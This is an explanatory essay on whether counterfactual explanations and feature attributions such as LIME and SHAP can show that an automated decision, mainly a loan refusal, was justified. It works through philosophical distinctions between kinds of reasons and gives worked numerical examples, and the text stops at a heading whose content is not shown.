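# Can counterfactual and post-hoc explanations show that an AI decision is justified?

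## What is a normative justification, and how does it differ from an explanation?

Banks, hospitals and employers use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide who gets a loan, a treatment or a job interview. Many of these systems are too complicated for anyone to understand how they work, so researchers have written separate software that produces post-hoc explanations, which are accounts of an output generated after the fact. A common type is the counterfactual explanation, which states how the input would need to have been different to change the output, such as "With $8,000 more income, you would have been approved." Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists disagree about whether such explanations can show that a decision was justified, as well as how it came about. Understanding the disagreement requires a few distinctions, most of which are older than AI.

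Suppose a bank refuses an applicant a loan. She may want to know what caused the refusal, and she may also want to know why refusing her was right. The bank might tell her, "You missed two payments last year, and that pushed your risk score over our limit." Even if this is true, it answers only the first question. She can still ask why two missed payments should disqualify her, or why the limit is set where it is.

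Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026) discuss a nearly identical case in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*. In their example, the bank first tells the applicant that his income is below the threshold needed to cover the instalments safely. He may well doubt that the threshold is legitimate. The bank then adds that its credit policy exists to keep people from taking on risks they cannot bear, and that the threshold comes from statistical models and regulatory guidelines. Tajouri and colleagues call the first answer an explanation and the second a justification.

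Most laws in this area require explanations rather than justifications. In the United States, lenders must give specific reasons when they refuse credit. In circulars from 2022–23, the federal consumer bureau said that lenders could not avoid this duty by claiming that their models were too complex to explain. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the bureau withdrew those circulars in May 2025, but the duty remains. The European Union's data protection regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, but Tajouri and colleagues point out that it does not explicitly require those decisions to be justified. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, thinks a technical explanation is not enough for a consumer, and interprets the EU's newer consumer credit rules as calling for a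 justification as well.

### What counts as a reason

Someone who asks "why?" may want a cause, a motive or, as Väyrynen (2019) argues in *Normative Explanation and Justification*, a justification. Philosophers distinguish these by sorting reasons into kinds.

A normative reason is, in the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's 1998 phrase, "a consideration that counts in favour of" a decision, whether or not anyone acted on it. A motivating reason is the consideration, good or bad, on which someone in fact acted. The same fact can be both. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016), a finance minister brings in a tax on sugary drinks. If she does it because the tax will reduce child obesity, her motivating reason is also a normative reason for the tax. If she does it to help her husband's low-sugar drinks company, the tax may still be a good idea, but her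 reason is not what makes it good. The encyclopedia quotes the philosopher Jonathan Dancy, who thinks the two labels mark different questions about reasons. On his view, to call a reason normative is to ask "whether it is a good reason".

Some facts explain an action without motivating the agent or favouring the action. Othello kills Desdemona because Iago has led him to believe that she is unfaithful. Her supposed infidelity motivates him, but nothing favours the killing, since she is innocent and even real infidelity would not favour murder. The fact that he believes she is unfaithful is a merely causal reason. It explains the killing, but Othello did not weigh it, and it does not favour what he did.

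In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) apply the distinction to AI, using the example of a blood donor called John. John suspects that he has caught a blood-borne disease. He could go to his doctor, but he can't be bothered. Instead, he gives blood for the first time at a donation van that visits his university, knowing that the transfusion service will test his blood and notify him if he has the disease. His motivating reason is intelligible, and Babic and colleagues allow that it is in one sense a good reason, because donating would be an effective way to find out. But it is a poor reason morally, because the doctor's test would settle the matter just as well without putting strangers at risk, and John knows this. On balance, he has most reason to see his doctor first.

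Knowing John's motive helps an onlooker a little, because it shows that the blood may carry a disease. But the explanation of his motive doesn't include the judgement that the recipients' safety matters more than John's convenience, so the onlooker has to supply it.

A person can have a normative or a motivating reason without having the other. *Reasons and Motivation* (Parfit, 1997) describes a man who jumps into a canal because of a false belief. The belief gives him a motivating reason to jump but no normative one. The canal is also frozen, which is an excellent reason not to jump, but it does not motivate him because he has not noticed the ice.

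A single normative reason does not by itself justify a decision, because there may also be reasons against it. Someone can have a reason to tell a joke because it is funny and a reason not to because it will embarrass a listener. A decision is justified when the normative reasons for it are sufficient to make it right or acceptable, even given the reasons against it. For example, two recent defaults are a reason to refuse a borrower a loan. In one of Tajouri and colleagues' invented dialogues, the borrower replies that a short illness caused the defaults and that all repayments since then have been on time. This reply gives a reason to approve the loan, which someone has to weigh against the defaults.

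Explanation and justification overlap, because an explanation of why a decision was right also justifies it, at least in part. Väyrynen argues that a complete explanation of why something is good, wrong or unfair must identify features that go at least some way towards justifying a response to it. Nobody expects that of an explanation of why water boils at 100°C. It is less clear whether an account of how an output came about can also help justify it.

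AI researchers draw roughly the same distinction. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, adopts a definition on which a justification explains why a decision is good but need not describe how it was made, although *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) notes that the field has not agreed on how to define either "justification" or "explanation". Tajouri and colleagues make the more contestable claim that a justification succeeds when the person who receives it finds the decision legitimate on reflection. They acknowledge the danger of this view with the example of a company that screens out applicants from outside one affluent neighbourhood. The company can say that it hires locally to strengthen the community, which sounds acceptable but may hide discrimination. Because people can accept a bad justification or reject a good one, their acceptance cannot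 be what makes a refusal right.

### Models and black boxes

A model here is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers train a credit model on records of past borrowers, using a procedure that adjusts the parameters until the outputs fit whether those borrowers repaid. The model that Tajouri and colleagues describe uses an applicant's income, employment status, existing debt and credit history to estimate the probability, from 0 to 1, that the applicant will fail to repay. The bank rejects the application if the estimate is above a threshold.

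A person can understand a model with only a handful of parameters by reading them. For example, one toy lending model multiplies income by −0.2, credit history by −0.3 and recent defaults by 0.5, then adds the results. Anyone can see from these weights that defaults push the score towards refusal and income pulls it back. A large neural network may have millions of parameters, and reading them will not help a loan officer or a doctor understand its decisions. Such a model is called a black box because people can inspect its inputs and outputs but cannot follow what happens in between.

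Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, borrow a distinction between two difficulties from the philosopher Anders Søgaard. Experts may be unable to say how training led to a model's particular parameters, or why the finished model turns a given input into a given output. A post-hoc explanation of a refused loan mainly addresses the second difficulty. Babic and colleagues note that some models are black boxes only because their developers claim them as trade secrets, so a black box need not be complex.

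### One refusal and the policy behind it

In the example from Tajouri and colleagues, nearly all of the bank's justification concerns the policy's purpose and the source of its threshold, rather than this applicant. If it justifies anything, it justifies a system, meaning the use of a given model, with its aim, data and threshold, on a whole population. Justifying the decision, by contrast, means giving reasons sufficient to make this one refusal right.

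The threshold for approving a loan shows why a system needs justifying. Suppose a bank earns $1,000 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses $9,000 on a default. If the probability of default is *p*, the bank expects to gain 1,000 × (1 − *p*) and lose 9,000 × *p*, so lending is profitable only if *p* is below 0.10. No amount of data on past borrowers can determine this threshold alone, because it also depends on which losses the bank counts. This calculation leaves out the loss to a person who would have repaid but is refused a loan. A public lender might reasonably include that loss and set a higher threshold.

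The bank refuses every applicant with a score of 0.12, though if the scores are accurate, about 88 in every 100 of them would have repaid. The policy may still be defensible. In the dialogue about the borrower who had been ill, the bank concedes that its general rule may not hold in this case and offers a review, which amounts to admitting that a reason for the rule may not be enough to justify the refusal. Conversely, a bank using a poor model will sometimes refuse someone whom any sensible lender would have refused. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, similarly distinguish an explanation of a specific bureaucratic decision from a higher-level explanation of an entire automated system, and argue that in most cases people have a right to neither.

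Philosophers disagree about whether decisions like the 88 refusals are wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses Judith Thomson's example of a person who flips a light switch at home and, through an unforeseeable coincidence, badly burns a neighbour. Some hold that what a person ought to do depends only on facts that person can know. Others say there are two verdicts, one relative to all the facts and one relative to what the person knows. On the second view, a bank can act properly on its evidence and still refuse someone it would have had reason to accept if it had known everything. An applicant who calls the refusal a mistake may mean that it was wrong given the bank's evidence or that it was wrong given all the facts.

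With systems, we also have to ask what needs justifying. Babic and colleagues imagine a flu outbreak in which doctors treat the sickest patients first, find that this has produced a severe racial imbalance, and switch midway to treating the poorest first. The final totals may be balanced, but the process still looks objectionable, or at least the switch needs its own reason.

### A sound prediction and a permissible decision

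"Justified" can also mean either that a prediction is well supported (epistemic justification) or that acting on it is permissible (moral justification). This ambiguity causes particular trouble in the medical literature.

Babic and colleagues illustrate the difference between explanation and justification with a palliative-care algorithm built by researchers at Stanford. The algorithm is a deep neural network that predicts from health records whether a patient will die within 3 to 12 months. Even if its predictions are excellent, whether a doctor should share one with the patient depends on the patient's dignity and autonomy, and on how the news would affect the rest of the patient's life. Explaining how the network arrived at the prediction would not settle whether the doctor should share it.

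A similar case arises in credit, where Górski mentions research on scoring borrowers with data from their social networks. Such data might well improve the forecast. But the EU's consumer credit directive confines lenders to relevant and accurate information about a person's income, expenses and other financial circumstances, so a lender there could have a better-supported prediction and not be allowed to use it. This restriction is legal rather than moral, but it shows the same difference between whether a prediction is well supported and whether using it is justified. Moral justification still depends on epistemic justification. A policy of lending only to people who can afford the repayments is little use to an applicant if the bank's estimate of what she can afford is poor.

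When medical writers discuss the "justification problem" with black boxes, they usually mean the epistemic question. Hatherley and colleagues describe the worry that clinicians are not justified in accepting a system's output if they cannot understand how the system reached it. Information about the system's reliability can partly address that worry, but it does much less to address doubts about whether the output should decide anything.

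### Two theses

The first of two claims to test is that post-hoc explanations do not reveal normative reasons. Babic and colleagues defend this claim in a weaker and a stronger form. In their introduction they write that post-hoc methods deliver "normative reasons (at most)". Later, discussing a patient who asks why an algorithm placed him low in the queue for a kidney, they argue that a post-hoc explanation does not offer a good normative reason, because the technical process that generates it does not reliably track moral considerations. The later version matters more because, if it is right, an applicant who has such an explanation still has no answer to her second question.

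The second claim is that post-hoc explanations are still worth having because they expose errors, including unfair ones. Hatherley and colleagues hold that these explanations can help clinicians tell correct outputs from incorrect ones, even if the explanations cannot justify those outputs. Górski rejects technical explanations as an answer to consumers but accepts that engineers can use them to look for bugs or biases.

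The two claims are consistent. The onlooker in John's case learned of a danger from John's motive, but already believed that the recipients' safety matters. Similarly, to adapt an example of Górski's, suppose an auditor who already thinks age should not count against a borrower reads that a 55-year-old would have got the loan at 50. The auditor has found a fault by applying a norm that the explanation did not supply. The auditor does need the explanation to be faithful, meaning that it correctly describes what the model's output depended on.

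## What do post-hoc explanations say about a decision?

A post-hoc explanation describes part of how a model's output depends on its inputs, and each method describes a different part. The two common types are counterfactual explanations and feature attributions, which give each input a number for its contribution to the output. LIME and SHAP, the best-known attribution methods, calculate these numbers differently.

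The differences are easiest to see in a model small enough to check by hand. Suppose a bank scores applicants with this formula, where income and debt are in thousands of dollars:

score = income − 2 × debt + 3 × years in current job

The bank approves anyone who scores at least 50. One applicant earns $60,000, owes $15,000 and has been in her job for four years. Her score is 60 − 30 + 12 = 42, so the bank refuses her. The formula is the whole model, so anyone can see what each explanation method leaves out.

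### Counterfactuals and the nearest change

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed counterfactual explanations to help people understand why they got a particular decision, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what they could change to get a different result in future. A counterfactual describes how the decision depended on facts about the person, so a lender using one doesn't have to convey the model's inner workings.

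Software finds the counterfactual by searching. Call the applicant's data *x*, the model *f* and the desired output *t*. The search looks for an alternative applicant *c* that makes this sum as small as possible:

λ × (*f*(*c*) − *t*)² + *d*(*x*, *c*)

The first term penalises an alternative whose output misses the target, and the second penalises distance from the real applicant. The software repeats the search with larger values of λ, which increase the penalty for missing the target, until the output is close enough to *t*.

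To measure distance, it needs a way to compare a thousand dollars of income with a year of employment. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each input by that input's spread in the data, then adding up the results:

*d*(*x*, *c*) = Σ |*x*ₖ − *c*ₖ| / MADₖ

The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the typical distance between people's values and the median. A change to an input counts as small if people differ a lot on that input.

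The refused applicant is 8 points short. She could close the gap with $8,000 more income, $4,000 less debt or about 2.7 more years in her job. Which of these changes is nearest depends on the spreads of income, debt and years in the job.

| | Income | Debt | Years in job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant's value | 60 | 15 | 4 |
| Change that closes the gap | +8 | −4 | +2.7 |
| Distance with spreads of 20, 5 and 4 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
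| Distance with spreads of 10, 10 and 4 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.67 |

With the first set of spreads, the software reports that she needed more income, and with the second, that she needed less debt. The applicant, formula and threshold are the same in both cases, and only the data about other people differ. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, give a similar example, in which one lender's data make a year of employment equivalent to $5,000 of income and a competitor's make it equivalent to $10,000. They think a better measure would be the money, effort or time each change requires of the applicant. But this varies from person to person, and the lender usually doesn't know it.

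The explanation also depends on how the software calculates distance. Adding up absolute changes, as above, tends to produce explanations that alter only a few inputs, which people find easier to follow. If the software squared the scaled changes before adding them, the explanation under the first set of spreads would combine about $5,000 more income, $600 less debt and seven more months in the job.

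Wachter and colleagues demonstrated the effect on a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades. The network predicted a below-average result for one student with a previous grade-point average of 2.7 and an entrance exam score of 18.3. The researchers then searched for changes that would raise the prediction to average. With unscaled squared distances, the search returned a grade-point average of 8.4, which is impossible, and an exam score of 20.6. With the weighted distance, the grade-point average stayed at 2.7 and the exam score rose to 34.9. They describe their weighted distance only as a sensible first choice, and recommend giving people several counterfactuals rather than just the nearest.

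*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* divides counterfactuals into those that give sufficient reasons and those that give necessary reasons. It finds that nearly all existing methods produce a single type of sufficient reason, so even several counterfactuals may all be of one kind.

*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes between sufficiency and necessity. In the loan example, an extra $8,000 of income would have been sufficient for approval but not necessary, because paying off $4,000 of debt would also have worked.

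### LIME and SHAP

LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to approximate a complicated model near one input with a simple one, usually a weighted sum. The software generates many altered versions of the input, runs the model on each and gives more weight to versions that resemble the original. It then fits a simple model *g* to the results by minimising

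Σ π(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))² + Ω(*g*)

Here *z* is an altered version, and its weight, π(*z*), shrinks as *z* gets further from the original. The coefficients of *g* are the explanation, and the last term, Ω(*g*), penalises complexity, for example by limiting how many inputs *g* can use.

If LIME works directly with the dollar amounts and years in the loan example, it recovers the coefficients 1, −2 and 3 for every applicant, because the bank's formula is already a weighted sum. If the bank replaces the penalty of 2 × debt with 0.1 × debt², each extra dollar of debt lowers the score more than the last. The graph of score against debt is now a curve, so the slope of LIME's fitted line depends on how much the applicant owes. Near an applicant who owes $5,000, LIME's coefficient for debt is about −1. At $15,000 it is about −3, and at $30,000 about −6, so each coefficient is accurate only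 for applicants with similar debt.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation that fits the model near one applicant may not fit it elsewhere, and that if the model is highly non-linear even near that applicant, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggest measuring how well the explanation fits the model and showing the user the result.

SHAP uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a group's winnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, apply it to a model's inputs. The calculation starts from the average prediction and reveals the applicant's inputs one at a time, recording how much each one moves the prediction. Because the order can matter, it averages the movements over all possible orders. With *n* inputs, the value for input *i* is

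φᵢ = Σ (*s*! × (*n* − *s* − 1)! / *n*!) × (*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*))

The sum runs over every set *S* of the other inputs, *s* is the number of inputs in that set, and *v*(*S*) is the expected prediction when only those inputs are known. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*.

For a weighted sum with independent inputs, all this reduces to each input's weight multiplied by its difference from the average. Suppose the average applicant earns $70,000, owes $10,000 and has spent five years in the job, which gives a score of 65. The refused applicant's Shapley values are then:

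- Income: 1 × (60 − 70) = −10
- Debt: −2 × (15 − 10) = −10
- Years in job: 3 × (4 − 5) = −3

These add up to −23, the difference between her score of 42 and the average of 65.

The order in which inputs are changed matters when they interact. Suppose the bank also deducts 6 points from anyone who both earns less than $65,000 and owes more than $12,000. If we start from the average applicant and change one input at a time, the deduction applies only once the second of these two inputs changes. Averaging over the orders attributes 3 points of the deduction to each input.

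Lundberg and Lee show that only one attribution of this additive form has three properties. The contributions add up to the prediction, and a missing input gets zero. If the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, that input's value does not fall. This attribution is unique only once someone has decided how to represent a missing input and whom to compare the applicant with. If the bank compares her with a group that averages $60,000 of income, $5,000 of debt and four years in the job, her Shapley values become 0, −20 and 0, so debt accounts for the whole shortfall.

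American lenders faced this choice long before SHAP. Barocas and colleagues describe 1985 official guidance suggesting two ways to identify the main reasons for refusing credit. A lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for those who barely passed. In a simple points system like the loan formula, the first comparison gives exactly the Shapley values above, and the second may rank the factors differently.

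### Different correct answers about one decision

Suppose the applicant asks which input counted most against her. SHAP, with the original averages, gives a tie between income and debt. The nearest counterfactual points to income or debt, depending on the spreads. LIME gives the largest coefficient to years in the job, but only because a year is a bigger unit than a thousand dollars. All three results correctly describe the same formula. They differ because "counted most" could mean her distance from the average, the smallest change that would get her approved, or the effect of one more unit.

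The disagreement is greater in realistic models. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) applied four attribution methods to one person's result from a model trained on census income data. One version of SHAP gave a large role to the first of the 12 inputs, while a method based on counterfactuals ranked the ninth input highest. On a German credit dataset with 20 inputs, they found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person.

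Explanations also vary between models that make nearly the same decisions. On a diabetes dataset, Bordt and colleagues trained two models that agreed on 94% of predictions. Even when both models made the same prediction for a patient, their SHAP values could differ. In the credit data, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for another. If a bank could reasonably have used either model, an applicant's explanation depends partly on which one the bank happened to pick.

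Bordt and colleagues conclude that a complicated model generally has no single true reason for its output. They compare choosing between two explanations to choosing between two ways of sorting data into clusters, where tests can exclude unreasonable answers but can't identify one correct one. The loan example supports a slightly narrower conclusion. The formula is a complete and correct account of that model, but there is no uniquely correct way to shorten it to one reason.

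### What the recipient can infer

Suppose a bank refuses Mr Jones, a graduate who earns $32,000, and tells him that $35,000 would have been enough. White and Garcez (2021) use this example in *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little* to argue that a counterfactual needs an equation to support it. His salary might have no effect on the model's decision until it reaches $35,000, or $34,000 might be enough if he also enrolled on an MBA. The bank's statement is true in both cases, so Mr Jones can't tell from it which kind of model the bank used.

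Their standard comes from the philosopher James Woodward. On his theory, a causal explanation needs a generalisation that relates causes to effects, and the actual values of the causes. The generalisation lets people answer a range of questions about what would have happened if things had been different. In the loan example, the formula and the applicant's three values would meet this standard. The statement about $8,000 more income is just one consequence of the formula and those values.

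White and Garcez favour methods that provide both parts. Their own method, CLEAR, fits an equation near the person, reports counterfactuals and shows how far the equation's estimates are from the model's. For one person in the census data, a neural network estimated a 0.26 probability of earning more than $50,000. Changing that person's status to married raised the estimate to 0.57, while CLEAR's equation predicted 0.61, an error of 0.04. This is more informative than a counterfactual alone. But White and Garcez accept that the equation may be too complicated for a bank customer, and suggest that a customer may only want to know which inputs had the most impact. That raises again the problem of how to rank the inputs.

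Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, prove more general results about what a recipient can learn. They represent the recipient's background knowledge as a set of functions, any of which could be the model. Learning the applicant's score rules out every function that would have given her a different one. An informative explanation must rule out more functions, in a way that restricts what the model could predict for other people. More precisely, for a large enough random sample of other cases, there must be some chance that the remaining functions can produce fewer patterns of predictions than they could before the explanation.

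By this definition, an explanation can be informative to one person and uninformative to another. If the loan applicant already knows that the score is a weighted sum, she can reconstruct the whole formula from her score and the coefficients 1, −2 and 3. If she knows only that the score varies smoothly, she can learn nothing about anyone else's score from the same coefficients. The proof is that any other smooth function that gives her a score of 42 can be changed in a tiny region around her so that its slopes there match the explanation, without changing the prediction for anyone in the sample.

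The results for SHAP are similar. Decision trees apply a series of yes-or-no tests to the input, and SHAP values are uninformative for them if the trees can be arbitrarily deep. The values become informative if the recipient knows a limit on the depth. For the complex models, any finite number of explanations is still uninformative.

Counterfactuals are a partial exception. If the software guarantees that a counterfactual is the nearest one, the counterfactual is informative even for complex functions, because everyone closer to the applicant must get the same result as her. With spreads of 20, 5 and 4, for example, the bank would also refuse anyone at a distance of less than 0.4 from her. But software used in practice searches without this guarantee. Each counterfactual it finds establishes the result for only one point, and the results for nearby points could follow almost any pattern.

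This definition is demanding. A counterfactual establishes that the bank would have approved an otherwise identical applicant earning exactly $68,000, but the definition does not count this because a random sample will almost never include that exact case. The definition also counts only what the recipient can rule out with certainty, although an applicant might reasonably think it unlikely that the bank would approve her at $68,000 and refuse her at $69,000.

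Such reversals are still possible. Barocas and colleagues describe a model that favours people with two to four years in their job over those with five or more, so an applicant who waited too long would lose her advantage. Günther and colleagues still expect explanations to help with exploring data and debugging code. For higher-stakes uses, they recommend adding information about how simple or stable the model is. For example, if the bank guaranteed that more income never lowers a score, the applicant could infer that any income above $68,000 would also have been enough.

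### Who chooses the explanation

The organisation that made the decision usually chooses which of the correct explanations to give. Barocas and colleagues examine both counterfactuals and the lists of "principal reasons" that American lenders give to people they refuse. A lender typically lists no more than four reasons, and can write "length of residence" without saying whether the applicant had lived there for too long or too short a time. Barocas and colleagues think such a list works more like a justification than a counterfactual does, because it is meant to identify what counted against the applicant, whereas a counterfactual is meant to give useful advice.

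The advice rests on assumptions that applicants may not notice. One is that a person can change one input while the others stay the same. Suppose the refused applicant follows the bank's suggestion by taking a new job that pays $8,000 more. Her years in the job drop to zero, so her score falls to 68 − 30 + 0 = 38. She would need to earn $80,000 to qualify on her first day. If she had stayed in her old job for two more years and received a $2,000 raise, she would have reached 50. The counterfactual was true, but it left out the condition that she keep her job.

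Another assumption is that the loan is the only thing at stake. Someone who needs a new job for its health insurance shouldn't stay in the old one to improve a credit score. To give better advice, the lender would need to know about the applicant's health, family and plans, and Barocas and colleagues point out that collecting this information would intrude on the autonomy that the explanation is meant to support. The lender may also retrain the model before the applicant returns, which could make the advice out of date.

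The lender's interests can also influence which counterfactual the applicant sees. Loans come at different interest rates, so one set of changes might qualify the applicant for an expensive loan and another for a cheap one. Barocas and colleagues warn that a lender could present the counterfactual that leads to the most profitable rate. The applicant might never learn that different changes could have qualified them for a cheaper loan.

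Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Explanation Hacking*, imagine a bank that refuses a 65-year-old man a loan. He would have got the loan if he had been five to ten years younger, or with $50,000 less debt and $20,000 more income a year. Age had the most weight in the decision. The counterfactual about debt and income gives him something he can act on, but it hides the main factor and makes the refusal look like a problem with his finances.

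They compare this kind of selection to p-hacking, in which researchers keep adjusting an analysis until it gives a statistically significant result. A complicated model can have thousands of counterfactuals for one decision, so a company can search for one that suits it, and even give different ones to different people, without saying anything false. In another of their examples, a fire spreads quickly through a block of flats because the developer broke the fire regulations. The landlord could truthfully tell the tenants that the fire wouldn't have spread if they had kept furniture away from the walls and installed several fountains.

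Sullivan and Kasirzadeh therefore want explanations to put understanding before advice by identifying the core factors behind a decision. This approach would rule out the landlord's answer. It is harder to apply when there are no obvious core factors, as in the loan formula, where the ranking depends on the comparison. They leave the method for identifying core factors to future research, but suggest looking for factors that remain important across many decision subjects.

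The freedom to choose how a decision is explained matters more when the people involved want different things. Bordt and colleagues call a setting cooperative if the parties share a goal, as when developers debug their own model, and adversarial if they don't, as when an applicant wants to challenge a bank. A developer can try several methods and keep whatever proves useful. A bank that expects a challenge has a reason to prefer explanations that are hard to dispute, and it can influence them through its choice of method, settings, model and comparison group. In one of their simulations, changing only the comparison group moved almost all of the attribution from one input to the other. Each choice may be defensible, so an outside examiner would struggle to show that the result was wrong. The simulations show how much a bank could change an explanation, but not how often banks do so.

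### Can an explanation be faithful?

Most of the explanations discussed so far describe the model accurately, but Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong". An explanation that matched everything the model computes would be equivalent to the model, and nobody would need the original. Any simpler explanation must therefore be inaccurate somewhere. Rudin adds that an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and a user who can't tell which cases it gets wrong has no basis for trusting it in any of them.

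An explanation can match a model's outputs without reflecting how the model produces them. Rudin imagines a model that predicts whether people will be arrested again from their age and criminal history, but not their race. Because both inputs correlate with race in the data, a second model could predict the first one's outputs fairly accurately from race. Used as an explanation, the second model would suggest that the first predicts a person's arrest because he is black, although the first doesn't use race. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made a mistake of this kind when it used a simple approximation of COMPAS, a proprietary risk score used in American courts, to argue that the score depended on race. Rudin would call such approximations summaries of predictions rather than explanations.

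Rudin's first argument shows that a simpler explanation can't be complete, but one reply is that an incomplete explanation can still be true. "With $8,000 more income you would have been approved" omits most of the loan formula but is still correct. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh note that counterfactual methods have an advantage here because they test the model itself instead of building a second model to imitate it. Rudin's objection is stronger against LIME, whose simple model can give different outputs from the original.

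Rudin also argues that an accurate explanation can omit so much that it makes no sense. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that affected a classifier's output. In Rudin's example, the maps for the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same for one photograph of a dog. Both maps may correctly show which parts of the photograph affected the output, but neither shows why the network assigned one label rather than the other. The reply about partial truth therefore answers the objection that the explanation is false, but doesn't show that it is useful.

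Other philosophers argue that some explanations are partly false but can still help. Scientists often use idealisations, which deliberately misdescribe something to make it easier to understand. *Understanding Idealization and Explainable AI* (2022) argues that LIME works in much the same way. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) adds the condition that users must know where and how an explanation departs from the model.

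But some simplifications mislead. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, agrees that science has not historically required strict fidelity to the truth, and asks what separates a useful idealisation from a deceptive one. Sullivan contrasts the ideal gas law, a useful idealisation, with a 2021 Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computing time, the model assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometres, while letting nitrogen from farms travel much further. This put too much of the blame on farms, and the simplification was later removed. An explanation of a loan refusal could mislead in the same way if it left out the bank's most questionable criterion.

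The understanding that idealisations can provide is also limited. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) argues that post-hoc explanations can help people grasp connections between a model's inputs and outputs, but can't explain how the model produced an output. Those connections may be enough for an applicant who wants to know what would have changed the decision.

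She is unlikely to meet the condition of knowing where the explanation departs from the model, since she usually sees only the explanation. She also can't judge this by how plausible the explanation sounds. Hatherley and colleagues mention a study in which explanation methods produced reassuring results for untrained models. Bordt and colleagues found that, on breast cancer data, the SHAP values from a model with 96% accuracy were hard to distinguish from those of a model trained on random labels. Someone with access to the model has to check whether the explanation matches it. This is simple for a counterfactual, because the bank can enter the altered application and see whether the model approves it.

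## Why would a true explanation of the model not justify its decision?

Suppose the bank has made that check, and what it tells the applicant about $8,000 more income is faithful to the model. Zerilli writes in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* that most research on explainable AI aims to help people assess whether an automated decision is justified. A true explanation gives the applicant something to assess, but however accurate it is, she still has to judge whether the decision is justified.

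### The argument in steps

1. A faithful explanation of a refusal identifies facts about the applicant on which the model's output depended.
2. An output can depend on a fact that does not count in favour of it.
3. To conclude that the refusal was justified, someone therefore needs a further premise: that these facts count in favour of refusing, and do so strongly enough to outweigh the reasons against it.
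4. The explanation does not supply this premise.
5. So a faithful explanation does not, by itself, show that the refusal was justified.

Premise 1 only spells out what "faithful" means. An example from Babic and colleagues supports premise 2. They imagine a simple, transparent algorithm for managing a queue for donated organs. It uses factors that everyone accepts and weighs them properly, except that it also cuts a patient's chances by a tenth if he drives a red sports car. Such a patient would learn from a faithful explanation that his car counted against him. He would then know why he was lower in the queue, and that part of the reason was no good.

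The example also shows that the problem isn't confined to black boxes, since the sports car algorithm is very easy to understand. In *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, Babic and Cohen (2023) dismissed explanations of black boxes as "fool's gold" and preferred models that people can understand directly, even if they are somewhat less accurate. Such models avoid the worry about unfaithful explanations, but a true explanation of a model's decision still may not justify it.

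Premise 4 is more open to challenge. Training produced the weight on debt because past borrowers with more debt defaulted more often, so the fact that the output depends on debt is some evidence that debt predicts default. But this evidence comes from what the applicant knows about how banks build models, not from the explanation. The explanation would read the same if an employee had typed in arbitrary weights, or if the weights came from sound records of people quite unlike her.

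### Two towns, one formula

A hypothetical bank lends in a mill town and a port, using the loan formula from the previous section with the same pass mark of 50 in both. Its policy is to lend only when it expects at least 90% of similar borrowers to repay, which is the break-even point calculated earlier for a gain of $1,000 and a loss of $9,000. Applicants in the two towns have the same range of incomes, debts and years in the job. But the mill keeps laying people off, so only 70% of the mill town's applicants with a score of 42 would repay, compared with 95% in the port.

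One applicant in each town has the same income, debt and years in the job as the woman the bank refused earlier.

| | Mill town | Port |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 42 | 42 |
| Nearest counterfactual | $8,000 more income | $8,000 more income |
| LIME coefficients (income, debt, years) | 1, −2, 3 | 1, −2, 3 |
| Shapley values (income, debt, years) | −10, −10, −3 | −10, −10, −3 |
| Similar applicants who would repay | 70% | 95% |
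| Bank's average result per loan | −$2,000 | +$500 |

Every explanation is true in both towns, but the bank's policy supports the refusal only in the mill town. In the port, the bank is turning away people it wants as customers.

The explanations match because of what goes into them. The methods in the table work from three things: the model *f*, the applicant's data *x*, and data *D* about other applicants' inputs. All three are the same in both towns, so a method that uses nothing else must give the same explanation in both. Whether the refusal fits the policy depends on a fourth quantity,

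P(repays | score = 42, town)

which cannot be calculated from *f*, *x* and *D*. This is why a more faithful explanation would not help.

The bank could add the town to the formula, and explanations would then include it. But the same gap would reappear if the mill recovered and repayments rose, because the new formula and its explanations would stay the same until the bank retrained the model. A method that also used repayment records could tell the towns apart, but it would be testing the model's accuracy rather than describing what the output depended on.

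In practice, the bank may not know the figures in the table either. If it refuses everyone with a score of 42, it never finds out how many of them would have repaid.

### Aim, evidence, threshold and authority

The two towns differ in the evidence that links an applicant's features to repayment. Justifying the refusal also requires at least three other things, which can change while the explanation stays the same.

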